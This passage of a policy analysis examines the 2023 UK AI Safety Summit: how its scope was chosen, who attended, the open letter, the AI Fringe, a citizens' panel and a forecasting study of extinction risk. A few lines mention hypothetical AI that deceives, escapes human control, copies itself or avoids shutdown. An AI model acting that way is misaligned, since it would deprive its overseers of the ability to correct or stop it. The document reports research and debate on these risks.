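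Officials cautioned that a view in the summary might come from many participants or from "at least one participant". They also noted that participants did not have to supply evidence, that the events did not test whether people agreed, and that some views were left out for lack of room. The summary is therefore a reliable record of views that someone expressed, but it does not show how much support they had.

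Officials wrote that participants "broadly agreed" with the summit's choice of frontier risks, despite their own caveat that the events had not checked for a shared position. The summary mentions no objections to the scope. It seems more likely that officials recorded some objections as "additional potential risks" than that nobody objected at these 24 events, since Edwards and the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected publicly and the CDEI board had raised its objections with a minister in person.

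### Was the scope fixed before people were asked?

The published steps, in order, were these:

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 7 June | Scope: the risks of AI, "including frontier systems" |
| 24 August | Scope: the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development" |
| Week before 4 September | Donelan holds a roundtable with civil society groups |
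| 4 September | Five objectives; scope: risks that the most powerful systems create or greatly worsen |
| 5 September | The CDEI board objects to the framing |
| 25 September | Scope: misuse and loss of control |
| 11 and 12 October | Events at the Turing Institute and the British Academy |
| 16 October | Programme adds a session on risks to society |
| 17 and 25 October | Events at techUK and the Royal Society |
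| 31 October | Summary of the 24 events |

The government had settled on frontier AI before it held any of its four official events, and had largely done so before Donelan's roundtable. The August announcement, which Bletchley Park (2023) dates to the 24th, already promised talks on frontier AI. ResearchConnect's *UK to Host World First Summit on Artificial Intelligence Safety in November* (2023) reproduces the text.

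Ministers said that the five objectives of 4 September built on "initial stakeholder consultation", but they published no account of that consultation. When the objectives came out, the government had already invited organisations that worked on frontier models, but had not confirmed arrangements for academics and civil society, according to techUK's *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*. Of the four degrees of involvement, most people got either a consultation or a seat at a meeting, after others had helped to set the agenda or at least had the chance to.

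When the UK government updated the introduction on 31 October, after the official events, it did not change the passages on the definition of frontier AI, the two categories of risk and the reasons for leaving out other harms. Officials added a note about the extra events and made small edits elsewhere. In late October the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* still described a summit about risks at the frontier, such as misuse by criminals and other non-state groups.

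The programme had changed by the time the UK government published it on 16 October. It included four roundtables on risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, but the fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, most of which the introduction had assigned to other processes. Four more roundtables covered what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

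Someone evidently decided between 25 September and 16 October that the summit should discuss social harms. The public criticism of the introduction and the events at the Turing Institute and the British Academy all came in those three weeks, and the CDEI board's warning came shortly before. Any of these, or a request from another government, could have caused the change, and no official explained it. The techUK and Royal Society events came too late to affect the published programme.

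The new session was also limited to frontier AI. Delegates could discuss a new chatbot that gives biased career advice, but an older, simpler program that wrongly flags benefit claimants for fraud would not obviously qualify. Critics had asked for the summit to have a different scope, but got one session on their subjects.

Outside advice may also have shaped the discussion paper that the UK government released for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). The paper covers social harms alongside misuse and loss of control. The reviewers whom officials thank in it include Christiano and Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman, who are better known for work on AI's effects on society. The reviewers only commented on drafts, so being named does not mean they endorsed the paper.

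The other trace is a request for a shared assessment of the evidence, which the summary calls a key theme of the events. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023) lists a 2 November statement by the summit's chair on such a report. The statement closely matches the request, but officials wrote the summary two days earlier and may have emphasized a request they already planned to grant.

### The claim of undue influence

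Critics attribute the summit's narrow scope to undue influence from AI companies and funders linked to effective altruism. They say these groups persuaded ministers to focus on future dangers, which spared current products from regulation.

Part of the case concerns the term "frontier AI", which Infosecurity Magazine traced to a paper that OpenAI published on 6 July. The magazine noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft adopted the term for their new industry group later that month. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier AI" a "moving-target term that excludes the existing models from governance". However, the government had already written of "frontier AI labs" on 7 June, so it cannot have taken the phrase from the July paper, though it may have picked it up in conversation with the companies.

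The industry group's definition covered models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The government used very similar wording but wrote "match or exceed", which includes the best current models. Officials acknowledged building on definitions from companies and civil society. If they borrowed the companies' definition, they also removed the feature Strait most objected to, though they still excluded older models.

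The companies' access to Sunak is better documented. He met the three company heads before he announced the summit, and the government quoted two of them in the announcement. The published record for those months shows no comparable meeting between Sunak and AI ethics researchers or civil society. Yet the resulting agenda did not obviously suit the companies, because it directed attention to their most valuable products. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny might have preferred a summit about AI in general. The taskforce wanted to test those products itself so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", and said that the leading laboratories had agreed to give it deep access to their models.

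The taskforce's staffing is the main evidence for the influence of the AI safety community. Its researchers included people with experience at Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The Center also became a partner of the taskforce just over three months after publishing the statement on extinction. By 30 October the taskforce had 11 partners working on subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI, according to Hogarth (2023).

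Sunak announced the summit before Hogarth's appointment, so the taskforce's recruits cannot have given him the idea. They could have helped to narrow the scope between June and September, and Clifford both represented Sunak in the summit preparations and served as vice-chair of the taskforce's board. But no published document identifies who drafted the scope or whose advice the drafters followed.

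The claim about funders has the weakest support. Many safety organisations belong to a community with ties to effective altruism, and critics infer that the community's donors gained influence through the people the government hired. The progress report lists those people's previous employers but not who funded them. Even a complete list of grants would not prove the claim, because a researcher may have worried about loss of control long before anyone paid for the work. The Record's investigation covered the end of the CDEI board and Hogarth's own investments, and did not trace any donor's money to a decision about the summit.

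Hogarth had invested in AI safety companies before he took the post. When a House of Lords committee asked him about conflicts of interest, he said he had been "divesting a load of valuable positions". The taskforce added that all its appointments would follow the department's ordinary rules on such conflicts. These replies address personal profit but not the wider complaint that people with similar ideas about AI were advising one another, which can happen even when nobody stands to gain financially.

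Both the official and press accounts have predictable gaps. The summary was written by officials of the government that had chosen the scope, and they had little reason to dwell on objections to that scope. The Record and Computer Weekly relied partly on anonymous sources who had lost their positions on the board or had left the centre. These sources know what happened in their own meetings but may only be guessing about the prime minister's office. Early drafts of the introduction, the invitation lists and notes of the meetings with companies would be much better evidence.

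Ministers may also have needed little persuading to focus on existential risk. The former board member who spoke to Computer Weekly thought this focus was easy because "it avoids having to consider the detail of what is happening now". Examining how a welfare office uses AI could embarrass the government that runs it, whereas a summit on future dangers let the government lead an international discussion. If so, the summit's scope might have been much the same with different advisers.

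## The Bletchley summit, the open letter against it and the AI Fringe

Ministers, company executives and researchers met for the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals had published an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity". The AI Fringe, an independent series of public events, opened at the British Library in London the same day. The records of all three help show whether AI's present harms were discussed and whether AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers engaged with each other.

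### Who was in the room

The UK government published a list of confirmed organisations the day before the summit:

| Group | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 |
| Governments, besides the UK | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 |

The list names no individuals. Some organisations evidently sent more than one person, since the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150.

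Academia and civil society made up the largest group, but only about 18 of its 46 members were charities, think tanks, campaign groups or private funders. Another 17 were universities or parts of universities. The rest included national academies, a British government research agency and a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that builds its own language models. No trade union was on the list. Half of the 40 organisations listed under industry had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

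The balance between AI ethics and AI safety depends on how one classifies the names:

| Way of counting | Present harms | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations under academia and civil society known mainly for this work | 7 | 7 |
| Adding institutions linked to a well-known specialist, and safety organisations listed under industry | 11 | 10 |
| Adding OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 11 | 13 |

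The first seven, which focus on present harms, are the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation, Real ML and Responsible AI UK. The seven that focus on extreme risks are the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy.

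The second row adds the institutions of four people who signed a statement by civil society participants: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa Okolo and Marietje Schaake. On the other side, it adds Apollo Research, Conjecture and Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Quebec. The third row counts three AI companies as representatives of AI safety because their heads had signed the statement on extinction. Many critics of the summit would reject that classification. Some entries could go in either column. For example, the University of California, Berkeley employs both Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, and Deborah Raji, a critic of such warnings.

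By any of these counts, researchers on present harms had a substantial presence, but people who represent workers did not. The list doesn't show who spoke most or whom the ministers listened to.

### The eight roundtables

On the first day, delegates split up for two sets of four roundtables. Journalists could not attend, so the main record is a set of summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Officials discussed the summaries with the chairs and published them that evening or soon after. The table shows where present harms came up.

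| Subject | Chair | Present harms in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | None |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | None |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | The main subject |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | None directly |
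| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Existing harms; unequal access to technology |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Global inequality |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British government chief scientific adviser | Risks of current models; concentration of power |

Schaake's roundtable was the main opportunity to raise AI ethics concerns. Its participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. They asked for tests that cover a system's effects on society and take account of the setting in which people use it. They also suggested that governments set standards through their own purchasing and appoint ordinary citizens to advisory boards.

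The programme of 16 October listed bias among this session's subjects, but the description published with the summary left the word out. The summary mentions threats to civil rights, fairness and equality, but refers to bias only as a problem that AI might help to solve. This could be an editing accident, and it doesn't show that nobody raised discrimination.

Participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether developers could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. They also thought the evidence was too weak to rule out an existential risk from future models, and they considered restricting or even pausing some development. Many sceptics could accept the first two conclusions, while many safety researchers could accept the third.

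McLean's group called AI safety a sociotechnical challenge and wanted social scientists to help study it. Donelan's group agreed that company policies were no substitute for government regulation, and wanted those policies improved within months. Ideas common in AI ethics thus came up in discussions that were not set aside for them. The summaries do not attribute points to speakers, so an ethics researcher may have argued for these ideas, or a safety researcher may already have held them.

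On the second day, Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. Several governments and companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before release. Countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, which Bengio would lead. Participants in a parallel session for ministers discussed disinformation and deepfakes in the coming year's elections, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November.

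In its overall summary, the UK government acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. Participants on both days also wanted officials to tackle current harms with the same energy, range of expertise and urgency as frontier risks. However, the practical commitments focused more on frontier risks. The testing plan and the scientific report both concerned frontier models. An £80 million programme for responsible AI, mainly in Africa, addressed unequal access, but nobody announced a comparable commitment on discrimination or the use of software to manage workers.

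### The Declaration and the original scope

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The table compares its text, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), with the scope that officials had set in September:

| Subject | Scope in September | Declaration in November |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | The summit's two priorities | Still the centre of the passage on frontier AI |
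| Misinformation | Left to other processes | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other processes | "Critically important" and urgent, with a welcome for work elsewhere |
| Mass automation | Left to other processes | Not mentioned |

The governments' Declaration is broader. It notes that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that this creates significant risks. Before discussing frontier AI, it lists fairness, accountability, privacy and bias among the issues that need attention. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic" harm but does not use the word "extinction".

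But the division of work barely changed. Governments welcomed other international efforts on everyday risks and kept their own joint agenda for frontier AI. That agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to deal with them, including tests and more openness from developers. It includes no promise to audit welfare algorithms.

Negotiators may have added the wider language because other countries wanted it, because criticism at home had worked, or because general statements about fairness are easy to sign. It is impossible to tell which from the published text. New Zealand, which was on the guest list, joined the Declaration almost a year later.

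### Harris's definition of AI safety

On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons required global action. She also described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and a young father who is wrongly jailed by police because of biased face recognition. She asked whether those harms were not "existential" for the people concerned, and said that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

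According to a White House background note (2023), one aim of the speech was to urge the international community to address everything from possible catastrophes to discrimination that was already happening. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the speech as a diplomatic version of civil society's criticism of the summit.

The British and American definitions of safety were similarly broad, but British officials had chosen to discuss only a few kinds of harm. Harris used her definition to argue for broad priorities. She presented reporting of unsafe AI in hospitals and the sharing of companies' test results as parts of one programme, and called voluntary commitments only an initial step towards legislation. Sunak was more hesitant about new laws. Mercedes Bunz noted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of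 the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that he had said it was hard to regulate something one did not fully understand. She objected that public bodies were already trying out such technology on citizens, for example in policing.

The disagreement was smaller than it may seem. The United States signed the Declaration and announced its own safety institute. Harris praised Sunak's leadership in bringing the participants together (*Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, 2023). Sunak had already said in a speech on 26 October that work on the frontier should go alongside action on immediate harms.

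Participants in Schaake's roundtable used "existential" as Harris did, describing social risks as an existential threat to democracy. Using the word for both social and catastrophic harms claims equal urgency for them, but makes it less useful for choosing remedies. A pensioner who loses his health cover needs a quick appeal and someone who can restore it, and neither would help against a biological weapon.

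### What the open letter objected to

Three organisations coordinated the letter to Sunak: the TUC, a federation of 48 British trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States signed it, as did Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. Some signatories had recently advised the government. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* names Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, who had sat on the CDEI's disbanded advisory board.

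The signatories' first complaint was that the summit focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks. They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm, judged by postcode when they apply for a loan, or watched by police using biometric surveillance. They also mentioned artists and small businesses that large technology companies were squeezing out. They argued that tackling these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Some safety researchers make the reverse argument, that work on extreme risks will also improve oversight of today's systems.

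The letter's second complaint was that the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI and had involved civil society only selectively. The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

Ministers could have met either demand without meeting the other. For example, they could have invited a trade union official to discuss biological weapons, or asked company lawyers to discuss unfair dismissal.

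The complaint about scope was partly right. Describing the whole summit as speculation about existential risks was an overstatement, because only one of the eight roundtables was about loss of control, and its participants were fairly restrained. But two of the other three sessions on risk covered misuse and sudden advances in capability, and even Schaake's session covered only frontier AI.

The letter's complaint about access was stronger for workers and people who had suffered harm than for research organisations, since two of its signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, were invited to the summit. Their signatures suggest that the letter was more than a protest by people who had not been invited.

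### The government's answer

The UK government does not appear to have published a direct reply. In its September introduction, it had already explained that a two-day event needed "a small and focused discussion" and would be limited to about 100 participants. It pointed everyone else to the official events and online questions.

A week after the summit, ministers defended the process in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said that addressing frontier risks did not rule out action on existing harms. They also said they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations, and that this had let a range of voices help shape key decisions.

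A limit on places is a good reason to turn most applicants away, but it doesn't determine who should get the places. The limit was also flexible, since about 150 people eventually came. One seat for the TUC, whose member unions represent 5.5 million people, would not have made the meeting much harder to manage. The claim about shaping decisions is also doubtful, because the government had fixed the main scope before its official events and changed little afterwards except the programme.

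Some people who otherwise welcomed the summit shared the concern about access. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said she would applaud having more people at the table to represent themselves, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

### The AI Fringe

The Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November, with its main talks at the British Library. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes it as completely independent of the summit. Its organisers wanted to bring together industry, civil society and academia, and to give a platform to communities that earlier discussions had often left out.

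The AI Fringe was independent of the government, but its partners included companies. Its own report lists 24 partners, among them Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and the software company Workday, as well as university research programmes, charities and professional bodies. The report does not state who paid or how much.

Five organisations edited the report: the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data, Responsible AI UK, the consultancy Milltown Partners and the AI company Faculty. They held quite different views of the summit. Connected by Data had helped organise the letter against it, while Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* contains an interview defending the summit's focus on the most advanced systems. Ten of the 24 partners, including Faculty and Google DeepMind, were also on the official list for Bletchley.

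The AI Fringe covered a much wider range of topics than the summit. On the fourth day, speakers discussed work, law and bias, safety cultures, and democracy, according to Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). Other sessions covered climate change, ways to verify online content, and the dangers of AI in biotechnology. British regulators of data protection, competition, communications and finance took part in a Fringe event, but no regulators attended the summit itself, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*.

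The report came out when the government responded to the white paper consultation. It has chapters on the views of academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel, 11 members of the public who attended the Fringe. The editors sought agreement within each group but did not try to negotiate a common position across all of them.

The chapters show that industry and civil society both wanted binding rules and properly funded regulators. Industry representatives also asked for practical ways to challenge AI decisions that affect people, and civil society wanted simple and transparent complaints procedures. A minister could have drafted a right of appeal based on these two requests.

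The differences were also useful to policymakers. Civil society contributors wanted new primary legislation and considered the voluntary codes discussed at the summit ineffective. Industry contributors thought the government's plan to rely on existing regulators was broadly appropriate, provided the regulators got enough money and authority. They also suggested that better public understanding of AI could reduce the need for uniform rules, though this might not help someone who has lost a job because of software she never chose to use.

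The report has no separate chapter on AI safety. The industry chapter calls for some provision against existential risks but argues that talk of exceptional future scenarios distracts from everyday effects. No contributor explains in detail why loss of control might be possible or responds to such an argument. Despite its variety, the report is therefore a poor record of any debate between AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers.

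### What participants reported

The most favourable account of relations between the two communities comes from the extreme-risk side. *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, by staff of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found "more agreement than disagreement" about risks and policy at the Fringe. The staff heard a general view that the risks of both frontier and less advanced systems mattered, and that tests of a model alone could not establish its safety. They also heard complaints that technology companies had inspired the summit's narrow focus.

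The centre had a stake in the summit's success. It had contributed to a government paper on safety practices, and its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was about to advise the technology department one day a week. She had also co-written *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, which criticised the usual division of the field, so she had reason to notice agreement.

Twelve civil society participants published a more critical account on the summit's first day, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They warned that the government had invited only a small subset of the organisations working on AI, and that they could not speak for the many communities AI affects. Schaake signed it on the day she chaired her roundtable, and the other signatories included the Algorithmic Justice League, AI Now and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

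The last name matters because the same think tank had emphasised agreement at the Fringe. It evidently saw no contradiction between finding common ground and complaining that too few people had been involved. The signatories asked for independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability, and stronger powers for regulators. They also wanted researchers to examine AI where people use it, free of industry influence. Most of the signatories had worked for such measures for years, so they too had an interest in presenting these measures as the obvious next step.

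Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between three groups. Some delegates feared human extinction, while others, notably those from Meta, thought AI's downsides were fairly mild. A third group, including Martin, saw separate and manageable problems, from biased public services to biological weapons. He worried that warnings about extinction would divert effort from nearer threats, as he believed warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack had once done.

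Martin's account is compatible with the think tank's, because he was describing the summit and the think tank was describing agreement at the Fringe. People can also agree that discrimination and loss of control both deserve attention, yet disagree about how to divide a budget between them. Martin doesn't treat AI ethics as a separate group, and the two communities were not the only parties at Bletchley. Like the other witnesses, he had a professional interest, since his career was in the practical security work he recommended.

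Gina Neff's diary, published by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, describes a dinner that a technology investment firm hosted for people who had attended the summit or the Fringe. Deborah Raji and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute met staff from the firm and from Google DeepMind there. Private dinners can lead to useful contacts, but unions and charities can make those contacts only if the hosts invite them.

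### Coexistence or something better?

The two groups seem to have worked alongside each other but separately for much of the week. Schaake's roundtable discussed risks to society, while others discussed misuse and loss of control. Most of the wider debate took place at the British Library. CSIS reported that most civil society organisations in town had gathered there because they had not been invited to the summit.

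The Fringe seems to have had no formal way to pass its conclusions to the summit. Only two of its five days came before the Bletchley meetings, and its report appeared months later, too late to change the agenda. Even the sharpest criticism may not have reached its targets. At the AI and Society Forum, a separate event on 31 October, Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation said that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped companies evade responsibility. Computer Weekly's article includes no reply from anyone who took the risk seriously.

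The summit can also be judged more favourably. It brought together researchers from both communities, and the later roundtables on policy and science covered current as well as future risks. Ten organisations were connected with both the summit and the Fringe. Biosecurity specialists from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took part in events that week alongside people who study work and discrimination. Without the summit, many of them might not have met or received so much press attention.

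The best evidence of cooperation is the statement by the 12 participants, in which a think tank concerned with extreme risks joined critics of the industry in asking for specific laws, including mandatory testing. The statement resembles an incompletely theorised agreement, because the signatories could want the same tests for different reasons. Other critics also saw room for cooperation. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Marsh thought that government access to models could help to check high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, provided that testers also examined labour conditions and environmental effects.

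Critical bridging would have meant, for example, delegates drafting a testing programme together and recording why some wanted to spend more time on biological weapons and others on discrimination. The published record contains no such work. The closed roundtables may have included some, and detailed minutes could change the verdict, but on the available evidence the summit and the Fringe were mostly compartmentalised coexistence. The joint statement was an exception, but a modest one, because only one of its 12 signatories came from an organisation known mainly for work on extreme risks.

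## Three formats for working through disagreement

At Bletchley and the British Library, people with different views of AI mostly worked side by side. Three exercises that began in 2023 required more of their participants. Connected by Data, which had helped organise the letter against the summit, brought members of the public to the AI Fringe to question experts and make recommendations. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, asked people who feared extinction from AI and people who doubted it to spend two months examining each other's reasons. The third is the scientific report that countries backed at Bletchley, now a series with more than 100 contributors.

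None of these was a direct meeting between AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers. The public panel had no experts as members, the forecasters disagreed only about extreme risks, and the report's contributors include people from both communities and many from neither. But all three left a fuller record than the closed roundtables.

### The People's Panel on AI

Tim Davies of Connected by Data had the idea for the panel after hearing a podcast about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot proposal and publishes an assessment for other voters. He circulated a note proposing a similar review of the summit and the Fringe, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* page. Organizers of such panels choose members by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other respects.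 Connected by Data described the panel's members, who came from across England, as representative.

The panel most likely had 11 members when it made its recommendations. Twelve people met on Zoom in the week before the summit, but Davies thanked only 11 by name at the end, and the report on the Fringe also counts 11. One person probably dropped out after the first call.

The Zoom call lasted two hours. The panel then met in London from Tuesday 31 October to Friday 3 November, with the facilitation firm Hopkins Van Mil running the discussions. On the first half-day, members talked about trust, privacy and the data that companies use to train models. They spent the second day at Fringe talks, trying out generative AI tools and questioning scientists one to one. On the third they considered what government, industry, universities and civil society should do, and on the fourth they presented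 seven recommendations, which Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, gives in full:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, and brings in the global south.
2. A British system in which experts supply evidence and the government makes decisions together with citizens.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes, workplaces and communities.
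4. Training for people whose work changes, perhaps with money from employers.
5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive work on a vision of life in which AI balances human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box" flight recorder for AI models.

The seventh is much more useful than the sixth, which gives an official almost nothing to act on. The recorder would protect a company's intellectual property in normal use, but the company could share the recorder's contents when something went wrong. Investigators would want such a record whether a model had rejected disabled applicants or helped someone attack a power station.

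Members also reviewed the week's events. They wanted to hear more about current harms, particularly from social media, the power of technologists, and practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They evidently saw no need to choose between current harms and catastrophic risks, and unlike the experts, they had no career or research grant in either field.

The panel's influence is harder to establish. Two members spoke at a techUK conference that December, and three took part in a session with more than 40 people from 11 businesses. The panel later advised Public Voices in AI, a research project that produced a web comic about AI and a workbook for developers, according to a session description from the research conference UKAIRS. The panel therefore continued in some form, as its fifth recommendation asked, though this work was for researchers, not ministers.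 At an event in March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) claimed that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. But Connected by Data ran the panel, and the talks and workshops don't show that it influenced a government decision.

An independent evaluation was due to finish in the week after 17 November, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023). That left time to ask members what they had learned and the audience what it thought of the presentation, but not to find out whether any policymaker had acted differently as a result.

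### What a public panel can and cannot settle

A public panel is most useful for the part of the dispute that depends on values, such as how long people should wait for a useful product while testers look for a rare danger. A panel can also consider whether an organisation should use AI for a task at all. One panel, for instance, resisted the use of AI in critical roles such as judge and juror.

Eleven people cannot work out in four days how likely a model is to escape human control, so they have to rely on the experts the organisers choose. The Fringe offered no proper debate between AI ethics experts and AI safety researchers, so members may have heard a better case for one side than for the other. The members' second recommendation left experts to supply the evidence.

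Such a panel also cannot stand in for the people AI harms. If one person in ten belongs to an affected group, a panel of 11 people drawn purely at random has a 31% chance of including nobody from it. Quotas help, but only for characteristics organisers think of in advance.

The organisers' own views may also have shaped the results. Three of the seven recommendations (the first, second and fifth) ask for a bigger role for citizens, which is Connected by Data's cause. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, argue that decisions about AI at work and in communities should include everyone. But members could easily have reached the same opinion unprompted after a week among experts. A second panel with different organisers would be a good test of the organisers' influence.

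### Two months of argument about extinction

In an adversarial collaboration, each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, and then both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI had reason to try this after its 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

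Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive project that FRI designed to find out whether either group was right.

The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had given well-reasoned estimates below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The other 11, whom FRI called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and FRI expected their estimates to exceed 10%. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

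Everyone began by estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years. From 1 April to 31 May 2023 they debated on a private online forum. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and could question three outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's view, and looked for questions whose answers might change both their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when a discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

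| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Even this overstates the effect of the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, soon after GPT-4 came out, and that reaction would have happened without the project. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their mean moved slightly away from the other group's.

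At the end, the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 100, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes that experts will agree once they listen to each other. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

### The questions behind the gap

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. In this project, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk and will usually be known by 2030. FRI turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how dangerous they would consider AI if it happened.

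Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that testers will find some alarming ability in AI by 2030. She will raise her estimate to 3.37% if they find it and lower it to 0.41% if they do not. Weighted by their likelihood, these two estimates average to her original 1%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. A good crux is a question where the two estimates are far apart and neither outcome is too improbable. This example is a fairly strong crux by their measure, yet even the alarming result would leave her estimate far below the concerned group's.

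One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Governments therefore have reason to fund such tests, since both groups would pay attention to the results, but should not expect them to end the disagreement.

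Most other good cruxes mattered to only one group. Concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted to know whether lethal new technologies or AI systems that harmfully sought power would appear. Near-term economic effects hardly mattered to either group, though people often bring them up. Both groups also expected to change their estimates considerably if their own peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted colleagues would be a sign of new evidence, but they could not rule out social pressure.

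The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another severe outcome, such as losing half the population, within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed widely over the speed of change. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

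These dates reflected different ideas of what counts as evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. This difference, one of the obstacles that Stix and Maas expected to be hard to remove, remained after eight weeks.

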